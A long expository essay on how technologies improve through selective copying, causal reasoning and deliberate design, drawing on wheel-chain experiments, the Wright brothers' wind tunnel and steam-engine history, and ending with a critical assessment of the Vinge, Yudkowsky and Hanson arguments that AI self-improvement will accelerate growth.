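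She also warns against assuming that people everywhere think about tools as people in modern Western societies do. Children in Vanuatu, for example, copy a demonstrator's useless actions more faithfully than American children do. Högberg and colleagues have a similar worry about the wheel experiments. The participants had studied basic physics at school and chose their arrangements on a computer, and some people in Gothenburg were surprised to discover that there was a real wheel in front of them.

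### Taking the causal structure away

All these experiments measured understanding and performance together, so they could not determine how much one contributed to the other. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex changed what participants had to reason about. They ran two online experiments, each with 90 chains of five people, for a total of 900 participants. Each person adjusted four settings with 12 positions each and could earn up to 40 pence per trial.

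Participants worked under one of three conditions. Some watched a simulated wheel roll. Others saw four abstract sliders with exactly the same payoffs as the wheel. For the rest, a computer had randomly shuffled the wheel's payoffs among the 20,736 arrangements. Each arrangement kept the same payoff within a chain, so these participants could repeat a good one, but its payoff gave them no information about any other arrangement.

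Average payoffs rose in all three conditions:

| Rise per generation | Random payoffs | Sliders that paid like the wheel | Simulated wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 1.3 pence | 1.6 pence | 1.2 pence |
| Second experiment | 1.0 pence | 1.0 pence | 0.7 pence |

When payoffs were random, participants could improve only by finding better arrangements by chance and keeping them, so improvement does not require causal understanding. But people did better when the payoffs had a causal structure. In the first experiment, participants using abstract sliders earned about 11 pence more per trial when the sliders had the same payoffs as the wheel than when payoffs were random.

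Much of this lead was an unintended effect of the experiment's design. Many participants began with a balanced wheel, although only 144 of the 20,736 possible arrangements are balanced. Balanced wheels always rolled and paid 22.6 pence on average, while unbalanced ones often failed to roll and averaged 8.4 pence. Participants using sliders may have chosen symmetrical patterns only because the patterns looked neat.

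Saral and colleagues removed this advantage in the second experiment. They doubled the weight on the right-hand spoke and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll down the track. The lead shrank to about 4 pence, roughly as much as the random-payoff chains gained over four handovers. It arose mainly in the first three generations, after which progress levelled off. The slowest wheels lie close to arrangements that don't roll at all and pay nothing, so knowing roughly which direction to go in was no longer enough. The lead persisted in the first experiment, where good arrangements had fewer failures around them.

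The physical setting did not improve performance in either experiment, although people who knew they were dealing with a wheel made sensible first guesses. They tended to put more weight at the top, and on the downhill side for a fast wheel or the uphill side for a slow one. They made these choices before any feedback, so they must already have had some understanding, but it was too vague to give them a lasting advantage. People with abstract sliders eventually found the same regions by watching the payoffs.

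However, the comparison with random payoffs probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because shuffling the payoffs also removed the tendency of similar arrangements to perform similarly. Even a simple program that moved one slider at a time and kept any improvement should do better with the wheel's payoffs than with random ones. The experiment therefore shows the combined benefit of reasoning and of this regularity in the payoffs. Adding chains of such programs would help to separate the two effects.

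### How far chance can go

Keeping the best of a series of random draws produces quick gains at first and then very slow ones. If no two arrangements pay the same, the tenth draw has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The expected number of times that a new best appears in *n* draws, counting the first draw, is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

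If every trial were a random draw, a chain's 25 trials would produce about 3.8 new bests. Trying all the remaining 20,711 arrangements would add fewer than seven more.

Each additional draw also usually adds less. If payoffs were spread evenly between 0 and 40 pence, the expected best would be 20 pence after one draw, 33.3 after five, 38.5 after 25 and 39.7 after 125. Henrich's model of skill has no upper limit, but the best result still rises only with the logarithm of the number of learners.

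A design with many features will almost never work if all of its features are chosen at random. People mostly avoid this problem by modifying designs that already work.

Even small random modifications become less likely to help as the number of features grows. The statistician Ronald Fisher made this argument about mutations in 1930. Imagine each design as a point in a space with one dimension per feature, where performance depends only on the distance *z* from the best design. A change of length *r* is an improvement only if

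cos *θ* > *r* / 2*z*

where *θ* is the angle between the change and the direct route to the best design. With more dimensions, a random change is more likely to be nearly at right angles to that route. If the change is half as long as the remaining distance, it helps about 34% of the time with four features, 14% with twenty and 0.6% with a hundred. Much smaller changes help almost half the time, but each one achieves little.

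Knowing which changes will improve a design is therefore more valuable when the design is complicated, but it is also harder. Saral and colleagues give the example of a bow maker who adjusts the string to make arrows faster and unintentionally increases vibration, which makes the bow worse overall. A person who understands one feature may not foresee such side effects, and that understanding may help less as the bow approaches its best design.

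A larger population can compensate by trying more changes. The wheel experiments had only one person per generation, so they probably underestimate what selective copying can do in a community.

### Which claim survives

Understanding contributed to improvement, at least for the devices researchers have tested. People with the simulated wheel made sensible choices before their first result, and they reversed the direction when the goal changed. In a basket-making experiment, people with no instruction or example to copy also planned and built working baskets. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* attributes their success to reasoning about cause and effect, but adds that such reasoning is less useful when a finished object does not reveal how it was made. Random payoffs support the claim that some improvement is possible without understanding, but not the claim that understanding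 contributed nothing.

Users often partly understand their tools. Hadza men knew some of a bow's trade-offs, and wheel-builders in Lille scored a little above chance. The evidence from Lyon and Gothenburg suggests that people can learn more about a device as they improve it, and that this learning is clearest when tests cover what they have practised. The claim that users did not understand what they improved is therefore too strong, unless it is about a particular feature, such as traces of cyanide that nobody can taste.

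The claim that nobody understood the whole is the most plausible of the three for complex traditional technologies, but none of the wheel experiments tests it. A physics teacher could explain the whole wheel, which has only two important properties, far fewer than a bow or a kayak. The evidence for the claim comes from how much people need to know to survive in places like the Arctic, and from skilled makers who can't explain parts of their own tools.

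This claim is also compatible with a large role for reasoning, since many people could each have understood a different part. Nobody has measured what share of real improvements came from people who expected their changes to help. Archaeologists could find identical bows from one maker who thickened his bow to make it shoot faster and another who had only a thick branch.

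## What deliberate design adds to cultural evolution

Deliberate design adds a predictive model to cultural evolution, which lets people reject bad variants without building them. The model can be an equation, a drawing, a miniature or a picture in someone's head. A bow maker who thickens a bow to make it shoot faster is designing in a small way, because he is predicting the result.

How much work this saves depends on how well the model separates good variants from bad ones. Suppose that a share *q* of all variants would be improvements, and that the model keeps a share *h* of these while letting through a share *f* of the bad ones. For each improvement, people then have to build an average of

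1 + (*f* / *h*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*

variants. If one variant in a hundred is an improvement, this gives:

| Model | Good variants kept | Bad variants let through | Variants considered per improvement | Variants built per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| Vague hunch | 60% | 50% | 167 | 84 |
| Fair model | 80% | 10% | 125 | 13 |
| Accurate model | 95% | 1% | 105 | 2 |

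The fair model avoids almost nine tenths of the building work, but it also discards one good idea in five, and nobody learns that those ideas were good. A model that rejects good variants more often than bad ones is worse than no model. Guided variation already relies on hunches, so it is unclear whether design is a separate process or only guided variation with better models.

### Creatures that test ideas in their heads

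*Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) describes and criticises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's tower of four kinds of creature, which are distinguished by how they adapt. Darwinian creatures adapt only through genetic mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, also try out actions and repeat the ones that bring rewards. Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, try actions in their heads and carry out only the promising ones. Popper said this allows our theories to "die in our stead". Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, think with tools they inherited from others, above all language, and so benefit from tests other people have already made.

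Dennett sometimes counted an animal as Popperian if it used any information from its surroundings to narrow what it tried, a standard that would include fish. Godfrey-Smith objects that this is too low, because an animal can narrow its options without assessing their consequences. The same objection helps define design. A potter who only uses river clay because her mother did has fewer options to try but hasn't predicted anything. She begins to design when she rejects another clay because she expects it to crack.

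Predicting the result of an untried action seems difficult. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It could learn to look for fruit on windy days, or realise that it can shake the branch itself. Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows and two-year-old children a puzzle box that posed a similar problem. The children worked out the new action, while the crows only repeated actions that had already brought them food.

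Godfrey-Smith also doubts that the upper floors of the tower come in a fixed order. Stingrays and tortoises can learn by imitation, so learning from others can come before the ability to test ideas mentally. In people the two abilities are hard to separate, since an engineer who tests an idea on paper uses mathematics that others invented. On Memetics' *Tower of optimisation* (2011) notes that Dennett proposed a further floor for the scientific method.

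### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began to work on flight in 1899, they wrote to the Smithsonian Institution and received papers with equations for the forces on a wing. NASA gives the one for lift as

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*ₗ

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *V* the speed of the air in miles per hour and *A* the area of the wing in square feet. Smeaton's coefficient, *k*, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot that meets the air head-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, *c*ₗ, is the wing's lift divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air.

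The brothers used an inherited value of 0.005 for *k* and took their lift coefficients from Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer who had died after a crash in 1896. They designed their 1901 glider, which weighed 100 pounds, to lift itself and a 150-pound pilot in a wind of 15 miles per hour. It produced only a third of the predicted lift. Because lift rises with the square of the speed, the glider would have needed a wind of about 26 miles per hour to lift the same load.

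The brothers estimated from their flights that *k* was about 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. John Smeaton, an eighteenth-century English engineer, had worked out the higher figure for windmills, and the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that people had accepted it for almost 150 years. Other published values were as low as 0.0027.

The new value of *k* lowered the predicted lift by a third, but the glider had fallen short by two thirds. The glider still produced only half the predicted lift, so the brothers suspected the lift coefficients too. A flight couldn't settle the question, because it tests only the product of *k* and *c*ₗ. They mounted a small wing and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel and rode through Dayton, Ohio. This showed that something was wrong, but the conditions were too hard to control.

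They therefore built a wind tunnel, a long wooden box with a fan at one end. A balance inside compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. This measured *c*ₗ without relying on any value of *k*, so they could test this one variable separately, like a dial on Simon's safe that clicks when it is set correctly.

According to NASA, the Wright brothers ran the tests between September and December 1901. They cut between 100 and 200 model wings from thin steel strip and tested them quickly. They chose about 30 for detailed study, changing only one feature from one model to the next. Some of the models had an area of six square inches, while the glider's wings had about 290 square feet, about 7,000 times as much.

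Between 1900 and 1905 the Wrights built six full-size aircraft, about one a year. At that rate, trying 30 wing shapes at full size would have taken 30 years, and trying all the models would have taken more than a century. The tunnel tests took about four months, and the work on the tunnel included nearly a month of smoothing the airflow. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the time saved, since the brothers could alter a glider between flights. But testing a bad design as a steel model wasted only a little metal and did not endanger a pilot.

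Lilienthal's figures were right for his own wings, which were short with curved outlines, but they did not apply to the Wrights' long, thin rectangular wings. The brothers used their new data to build a much better glider in 1902 and to design the propellers of their 1903 aeroplane. According to the Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company, nobody before the Wrights had checked laboratory results of this kind against actual flights.

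The Wrights depended on inherited knowledge even when they corrected it. Without the equation, they would not have known that their glider was producing too little lift, or which two numbers might be wrong. They still relied on trial and error, but they used much cheaper objects, which let them make many more trials than they could have made with gliders. The equation then let them apply the results to a full-size wing.

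### A century of steam engines without a theory of heat

In Thomas Newcomen's 1712 engine, steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it. This left a partial vacuum, so the weight of the air above pushed the piston down and worked a mine pump at the other end of a beam. Frenken and Nuvolari (2003), in *The early development of the steam engine*, explain that the engine burned a lot of coal because every stroke cooled the cylinder, which then had to be heated again for the next. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot, which roughly doubled the efficiency.

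Crawford (2018) argues that engineers needed thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, to optimise the steam engine but not to invent it. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines only in 1824, more than a century after Newcomen's engine, and thermodynamics did not have a solid footing until after 1850. But the makers of the early engines did know something about air pressure, and Crawford argues that the invention depended on some scientific understanding of the atmosphere.

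Knowledge of air pressure helped Watt design his invention before he built anything. *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived*, in The New Atlantis, quotes him recalling that he had the whole device "arranged in my mind" during a walk in 1765. He had thought of removing water from the condenser with either a pump or a pipe running down 35 or 36 feet. The air can hold up a column of water only about 34 feet high, so water in a longer pipe would drain away even with a vacuum above it. Watt could predict this although he had no theory of how heat produces work.

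Later engineers improved the engine a great deal through payoff-biased copying, comparing results and copying the designs that performed best. They had unusually good information in Cornwall, where coal was expensive and mine owners paid for monthly reports on their engines, beginning in 1811. The reports described each engine's design and its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel of coal. The best engines reached a duty of more than 40 million in the 1810s and more than 80 million by the late 1820s.

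In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer argued that these figures had to be exaggerated. Using the theory that heat is a fluid, called caloric, he calculated that no steam engine could have a duty above 44 million. The theory was wrong, and the figures for the Cornish engines were accurate. An engineer who trusted Palmer's calculation would have rejected the best designs available, and would have done better with no model at all.

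Thermodynamics eventually supplied a better limit. In modern form, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − *T*(cold) / *T*(hot)

where *T*(hot) is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat, *T*(cold) is the temperature at which it gives heat off, and both count from absolute zero (−273°C). With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 16%. Raising the steam to 150°C increases it to 26%, but if the engine releases that steam into the air at 100°C instead of condensing it, the limit falls to 12%. Cornish engineers had already found by experience that high-pressure steam and a condenser worked well together. The formula explains why, and it also applies to engines that nobody has built.

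Knowing the limit did not immediately bring engines close to it. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) reports that a typical ocean steamship of the 1860s burned five pounds of coal per horsepower per hour, which is an efficiency of about 4% with ordinary coal. That is not much better than some of the poorer engines of Carnot's time, for which APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) gives 3%.

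The steam turbine, in which steam turns a wheel directly, owed more to measurement. Thousands of inventors had tried to build one before Charles Parsons succeeded in the 1880s. *The Steam Turbine* describes how he used tables of the properties of steam by Henri Victor Regnault, a French scientist who had spent nearly thirty years compiling them without setting out to build a turbine. Parsons learned from the tables that a turbine was possible in principle, and they saved him work by helping him rule out designs that would fail.

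### The case for continuity

*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) argues that societies invent things much as brains produce thoughts, through connections among many parts rather than one exceptional part. It attributes inventions mainly to lucky accidents, small improvements and new combinations of what a population already knows. At least 22 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised the accident's value because he already knew the rubber industry's problems.

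Muthukrishna and Henrich's examples include the steam engine and the aeroplane. The Wright brothers fit well in many ways, since they combined Smeaton's and Lilienthal's work with tools and materials from their bicycle shop. Simultaneous discovery also supports the idea. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population and travelled among islands before each thought of natural selection.

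Connections between people seem to increase invention. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, cite a study that found patents per person doubled in American counties in the two decades after a railway arrived. A railway also brings customers and investors, so the exchange of ideas may not explain the whole increase. Their evidence from immigration is harder to explain by customers and investors. After the United States restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe in 1924, patenting fell by two thirds in the 36 fields where eastern Europeans had been contributing.

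This evidence is about the supply of ideas, and it doesn't show how inventors choose among them. A thousand known parts and techniques can form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can build them all, so inventors must reject nearly all of them without trying them. Simultaneous discovery doesn't settle how they do this either, because two people might stumble on the same combination or reason their way to it from the same theory. Muthukrishna and Henrich acknowledge that they rely on selected cases and that nobody has systematically measured how much luck contributes.

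Other researchers have included design in cultural evolution without playing down foresight. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) distinguish "agentic" forces, which depend on decisions and include deliberate innovation, from forces that just happen, such as copying errors. Frenken and Nuvolari treat the steam engine's development as a search through possible designs. They found that engines became more varied between 1760 and 1800 as different designs came to suit different users. Newcomen's engine, for example, long remained in use alongside Watt's because it cost less to buy and some users had cheap coal. Frenken and Nuvolari compare their approach with Walter Vincenti's, which described even aircraft engineering in Campbell's terms, as blind variation and selective retention.

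### The case for a difference in kind

Selective copying can reach a design only through earlier versions that somebody found worth keeping. Each Cornish engine, for example, had to pump water well enough for its owner to keep using it. A reliable theory removes this restriction because people can use it to work out a design very different from existing ones and build it without making the intermediate versions.

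The atomic bomb is an extreme case because its makers could not start with a feeble bomb and improve it over generations. Too little uranium produces no nuclear explosion at all. Physicists instead measured the properties of uranium in laboratories and calculated how a bomb would behave. They were so sure of the uranium design that the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima in 1945 without first testing a complete one. They were less sure of the plutonium bomb, which used a more complicated mechanism, so they first tested one in the New Mexico desert.

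Even here, the physicists depended on others' discoveries and on many experiments with parts and materials. The collective brain is therefore a good account of where their knowledge came from, but a poorer one of how they used it, because they had no working bomb to copy or modify.

Few technologies are this predictable. The physicists could measure the most important properties separately and combine them in equations they trusted. Bows and ships are harder to predict because so many of their features affect one another, as shipbuilders found when they adopted the sternpost rudder. Science has therefore extended the search for new designs much further in some technologies than in others, and a theory's success with one machine is weak evidence of how predictable the next will be.

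### Institutions that store and test results

A designer's model is only as good as the results that other people recorded and checked. Writing and printing preserve far more detail than memory, and let a designer like Parsons use measurements made by someone he never worked with. But they preserve mistakes just as well. Smeaton's inaccurate coefficient lasted almost 150 years because people kept reusing it without checking it properly.

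Experiments provide that check, particularly when they isolate a cause. Someone who compares two boats in daily use has to allow for different crews, loads and weather. The Wrights could change the shape of a wing and leave everything else the same, so they learned something about wings in general from each result, as well as about that model.

Patents reward inventors and put descriptions of inventions on record, but they also stop others from using those inventions. In 1780 James Pickard patented the use of a crank and flywheel to make a steam engine turn a wheel. Watt had to devise a more awkward set of gears and went back to the crank when the patent expired in 1794. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite historical evidence that patents are often too strong, as well as a study of drug patents in 92 countries that suggests a moderate level of protection works best. The Cornish mine owners made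 rapid progress by publishing their results for everyone.

Peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal publishes it, can catch errors with little effort before anyone builds on them. Henrich and Muthukrishna point out that people find flaws in others' arguments more easily than in their own, and that scientific journals and conferences take advantage of this. But reviewers rarely repeat the experiments, and they may share the author's assumptions. Palmer's mistaken limit appeared in the journal of Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers.

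Scientists also inherit rules about what counts as evidence. For more than 2,000 years, Chinese emperors consulted dream interpreters about important decisions. A modern physicist would not cite a dream or an ancient sage to support a theory, but Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that most people who reject such evidence have never examined the case against it. They learned the rule from others. In this sense science is a product of cultural evolution, although the models it produces make later search less dependent on copying.

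### Where the boundary lies

The clearest test for deliberate design is whether anyone rejected a variant because they predicted its consequences. A potter who copies her neighbour's kiln because it cracks fewer pots is not designing, however good the kiln is. Parsons was designing when he used tables of steam data to rule out turbines he had never built. Because the test depends on what people did, it is often impossible to tell from the finished object whether it was designed.

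People's predictions differ in how accurate they are and in whether they hold only for small changes to familiar things or also for things nobody has tried. The wheel-builders in Lille had little more than hunches, while Watt could predict the behaviour of water and air but not the efficiency of his engine. Guided variation gradually becomes design along this range, with no natural dividing line. But the practical difference between the two ends is large. In the table, someone with a vague hunch avoids 16 builds out of a hundred, and someone with an accurate model avoids 98.

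A single machine can also fall at several points on the range. An engineer in the 1860s could calculate how much work hotter steam might yield but had to rely much more on experience to judge whether the boiler would survive the pressure.

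## The argument that each search process is faster than the last

Genetic selection, cumulative culture and deliberate design can look like a series in which each process is faster than the one before. Several writers on AI infer from this pattern that AI-driven improvement will be faster still (the acceleration argument).

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used this argument to explain why machines more intelligent than people would bring very rapid change. In natural selection, he wrote, the world acts as its own simulator, because each variant is tested by whether it lives or dies. People can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds, he argued, would bring a change as large as the one from animals to people. Vinge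 called this the best analogy he could see and offered no measurements. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Taken literally, the analogy is only about speed, and Vinge doubted that speed mattered most. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight.

### Yudkowsky's protected level

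In a 2008 essay, *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky focuses the argument on the quality of the searcher. He treats natural selection and human intelligence as "optimization processes", which find very small targets in a large space of possibilities. He writes that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complicated new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

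Yudkowsky distinguishes what a process improves from the process itself. Genetic selection produces cats and butterflies by mutation, recombination and differences in survival. A cat is far more complicated than that procedure, but a better cat doesn't make selection work better. There are a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which changed selection itself by letting it combine useful genes from different families. Yudkowsky counts cells and DNA as similar changes.

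Yudkowsky sees the same separation in human history. One discovery makes the next easier, so discoveries can come faster and faster, but the brains that make them are much the same as those of the first farmers. He calls the brain a "protected" level because nothing people invent rewrites it. Writing and the scientific method did change how people think, but he considers their effect on the brain shallow.

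An AI that could rewrite its own code would have no such protected level. It could change the part that does the searching, and the improved searcher might then find further improvements to itself. In the debate that he and the economist Robin Hanson held on their shared blog later that year, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he compared this to a labourer with a wheelbarrow. If the labourer pushes at a constant speed *c*, the distance covered is

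*x* = *ct*

but if the speed is always *c* times the distance covered so far, starting from *x*₀, the distance is

*x* = *x*₀*e*^(*ct*)

which grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky conceded that all of this was "still mere analogic reasoning" and good for qualitative predictions at best. He was confident that a self-improving AI would speed up progress, but did not claim that the size of the speedup could be inferred from history.

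### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) did extract a number from history, but he used a different series, estimates of world economic output over two million years. He fitted three exponential curves to them, one each for foraging (which he calls "hunting"), farming and industry. In each of these growth modes, output doubles at a regular interval until a faster mode takes over. He also included the growth of the largest animal brains, as the most relevant trend before the human economy existed.

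| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | About 65,000-fold, in brain size |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 150 times | About 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times | More than 590-fold so far |

To join two modes, Hanson used the formula

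output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

where *x* is the output of the older mode, *y* that of the newer one, and *a* sets how abruptly the newer one takes over. If *a* is 1, the two simply add up. A higher value makes the change sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. The best fit for farming was 2.4, perhaps because farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour. For industry it was 0.094, so the industrial mode was still taking over when Hanson wrote. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and 6.3 years is the rate towards which the curve was heading.

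Hanson then assumed that the next mode would speed up growth as much as one of the three earlier changes had. Output would double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Even the slowest of these rates would multiply the world economy by about seven million in a year. The date was much less certain. Depending on the assumptions, the new mode would take over in 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120, or should already have done so in 1976 or 1996.

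Hanson suggests that faster modes did not begin sooner because each may need an economy of a certain size or density, or a certain level of technology. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, he names machine intelligence as a tool that could bring about the next mode. The published version said he expected an upheaval greater than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he called that wording a bit too bold, since his draft had said only that such an upheaval might happen.

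As a check, Hanson refitted the curves using only data from before 1900. The doubling time for industry came out at 6.4 years, almost the same as in the full fit. But the model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The full fit puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020, when output should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years. Conventional GDP figures show slower growth than that since then.

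### One runaway system or a faster economy

Hanson expected a faster mode to spread across the whole economy, as farming and industry had. In the 2008 debate he put the chance of a single AI suddenly going from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and judged that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson's main reason was that useful knowledge leaks. People could copy their neighbours' crops and machines, so early farmers and industrialists never got very far ahead of everyone else.

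Hanson also pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community of makers and users, which a small team can't supply, however good its main ideas are. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse makes people only slightly better at inventing things, and that the result might have been very different if every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

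Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to extending a trend after its causes have changed. Computer chips improved at a regular pace for decades, but the engineers who produced that pace were humans thinking at human speed. There is little reason to expect the same pace if the engineers think a million times faster. He also complained that Hanson's method gave the same forecast whatever the next great invention was. In his view, successive drugs that each added five IQ points might shorten the economy's doubling time to seven years or so, while a self-improving AI could grow much faster than doubling every month. Hanson answered that he meant his figure as an estimate for an unknown invention. He put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

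Hanson also tested Yudkowsky's account against the past. He reasoned that if changes to the searcher matter most, growth should have jumped most when human culture appeared, and next most with cells, sex, writing and science. He did not find this pattern. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve farming. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution, and Hanson attributed the one that did occur to networks of specialists.

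Yudkowsky said that he had never meant such a strict ranking. An invention that leaves the searcher unchanged can still have enormous effects if it opens up many new possibilities, as farming did when it led to cities, specialists and writing. Hanson accepted that an invention's effect depends on much more than whether it changes the searcher. The clarification makes Yudkowsky's account more believable but harder to test. If growth can speed up a great deal with or without a change to the searcher, past speed-ups don't show how much such a change contributes.

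### The argument in five premises

In its general form, the acceleration argument needs five premises:

1. Genetic selection, culture and design do comparable work.
2. Each was faster than the one before it.
3. The gain in speed came from a better way of searching.
4. AI improves the way of searching again.
5. Nothing else will limit the rate.

Hanson's forecast does not need all of these. It requires only that growth has repeatedly sped up by similar factors, and that whatever caused this is likely to do so again.

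Yudkowsky's comparison of the speeds of a programmer and natural selection is less informative because the two are doing different jobs. A cat heals its own wounds, finds its own food and reproduces, and no programmer has designed a machine that does all of this. Counting only the programmer's afternoon also omits the decades that other people spent developing the computer and the programming language.

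Where researchers have measured genes and culture in the same way, culture has usually been faster, by a factor of 1.5 to about 300. No comparable figure exists for design and culture. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel suggests that design can be much faster, but Cornish engineers also improved their steam engines quickly, mostly by copying whichever designs did well. Design seems to be faster at some jobs, especially where designers have an accurate model, but this evidence doesn't show that it is faster in general.

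Hanson avoids part of this problem by using a single measure, economic output. But his modes don't match the stages of genes, culture and design. Foragers, farmers and factory owners all relied on cumulative culture, with more deliberate design in the industrial period. His only step from genetic selection to culture compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. His figures are therefore evidence that the growth of human economies has sped up, but they can't fill the gaps in Vinge's series.

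### A short list, drawn up afterwards

The series from genes to culture to design contains two steps, and Hanson's contains two or three, depending on whether brains count as a stage. If each new process were as likely to be slower as faster, two steps would both bring a speedup by chance a quarter of the time, and three would all do so an eighth of the time. The pattern would be weak evidence of a general trend even if someone had fixed the list of stages beforehand.

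The apparent acceleration may result from how the stages are chosen. Historians recognise a new stage because it transformed the world, and slow processes rarely do that. Suppose a hundred new ways of searching have appeared, and 97 of them were slower than what already existed and stayed unimportant. A list of the other three would show unbroken acceleration, even though most new processes were slower. Hanson describes something similar within the economy, where some part is often growing much faster than the whole, but almost every such part slows down when the size of the whole economy begins to limit it.

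The number of stages is also a matter of choice. Campbell had eleven levels, while Dennett had four kinds of creature. Hanson's preferred model has three human growth modes and an average error of 1.7%, but a simpler sum of four exponentials has an average error of 1.8%. He found the extra mode, which falls between farming and industry and has a doubling time of 58 years, hard to interpret. When he used this model to forecast the next mode, the doubling time ranged from under three weeks to four years. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, which he called "remarkably precise", therefore depends on choosing one of two models that fit almost equally well.

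The early data are thin as well. Only two of Hanson's 54 points are older than 10,000 BC. They put the population at about 10,000 two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. These two points alone imply that the population doubled every 222,000 years, so the figure for foraging could come almost entirely from them. If the first estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the doubling time changes by only about a fifth. But two points can't show whether the population grew steadily between them or in bursts separated by long declines.

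A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had modelled the same history, thought the data were so bad that advanced mathematics might add nothing to a verbal debate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says it is unclear how much weight such trends deserve in forecasting. Hanson's own claim became more cautious. One version of his paper says that a dramatic change "will likely" come within a century, while his abstract for another says that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

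These weaknesses are most serious for forecasts that simply extend the series. They matter less for Yudkowsky's forecast because he proposes a cause for the acceleration. If a searcher that can improve itself speeds up, the number of earlier stages matters little. His argument therefore depends on what made the earlier processes faster and on what a self-improving AI would change.

### Better searching or more of it

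Yudkowsky attributes the speed of a search to three factors: how many good options lie close to the present design, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the searcher uses those resources. Only an increase in the third is clearly a better way of searching. Farming, for example, at first increased the number of searchers by supporting perhaps a hundred times as many people as foraging on the same land. Yudkowsky thought each farmer may have been slightly worse at solving problems, because farmers ate less well than foragers.

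Hanson gives a more general account, quoted in Econlib (2008), in which growth slows as innovators use up the easy ideas and speeds up as a larger economy lets people explore more of the rest. Growth accelerates if the second effect is stronger, and neither effect requires anyone to search more skilfully.

Cultural evolution is faster than genetic evolution partly because its method is better, since people can copy a good practice from anyone instead of having to inherit it. But larger populations and more contact between people are strong alternative explanations for the speed-up within human history, and nobody has worked out how much these and better methods each contributed.

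If the number of searchers explains most of the past acceleration, AI could speed up progress by adding millions more. But each would need chips and electricity, and extra searchers usually bring diminishing returns, as extra learners do in Henrich's model.

### What it takes to improve a searcher

Yudkowsky's contrast between AI and everything before it depends on what counts as the searcher. If the searcher is the individual brain, he is roughly right that culture has not changed it, at least since farming began. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, however, proposes that over a longer period human brains grew partly because there was more and more worth learning from other people. If so, culture did change the searcher, but very slowly and only through genetic selection.

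If the searcher is a whole society, as Muthukrishna and Henrich's idea of a collective brain implies, people have been improving it for thousands of years. Writing let societies store more knowledge, schools trained people faster, and railways connected them. An AI that improves AI would then be a more extreme case of a familiar process. This view fits the history of invention better than Yudkowsky's does. But a society can't rewrite the workings of its members' brains, and Yudkowsky is right that nobody has seen what happens when a capable searcher can rewrite its own workings.

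Access to one's own workings isn't enough to sustain self-improvement, as two of Yudkowsky's examples show. An optimizing compiler is a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Suppose one makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more savings. On generous assumptions, it will be 24% faster after the second round and 24.8% faster after the third, but it will never get beyond 25%.

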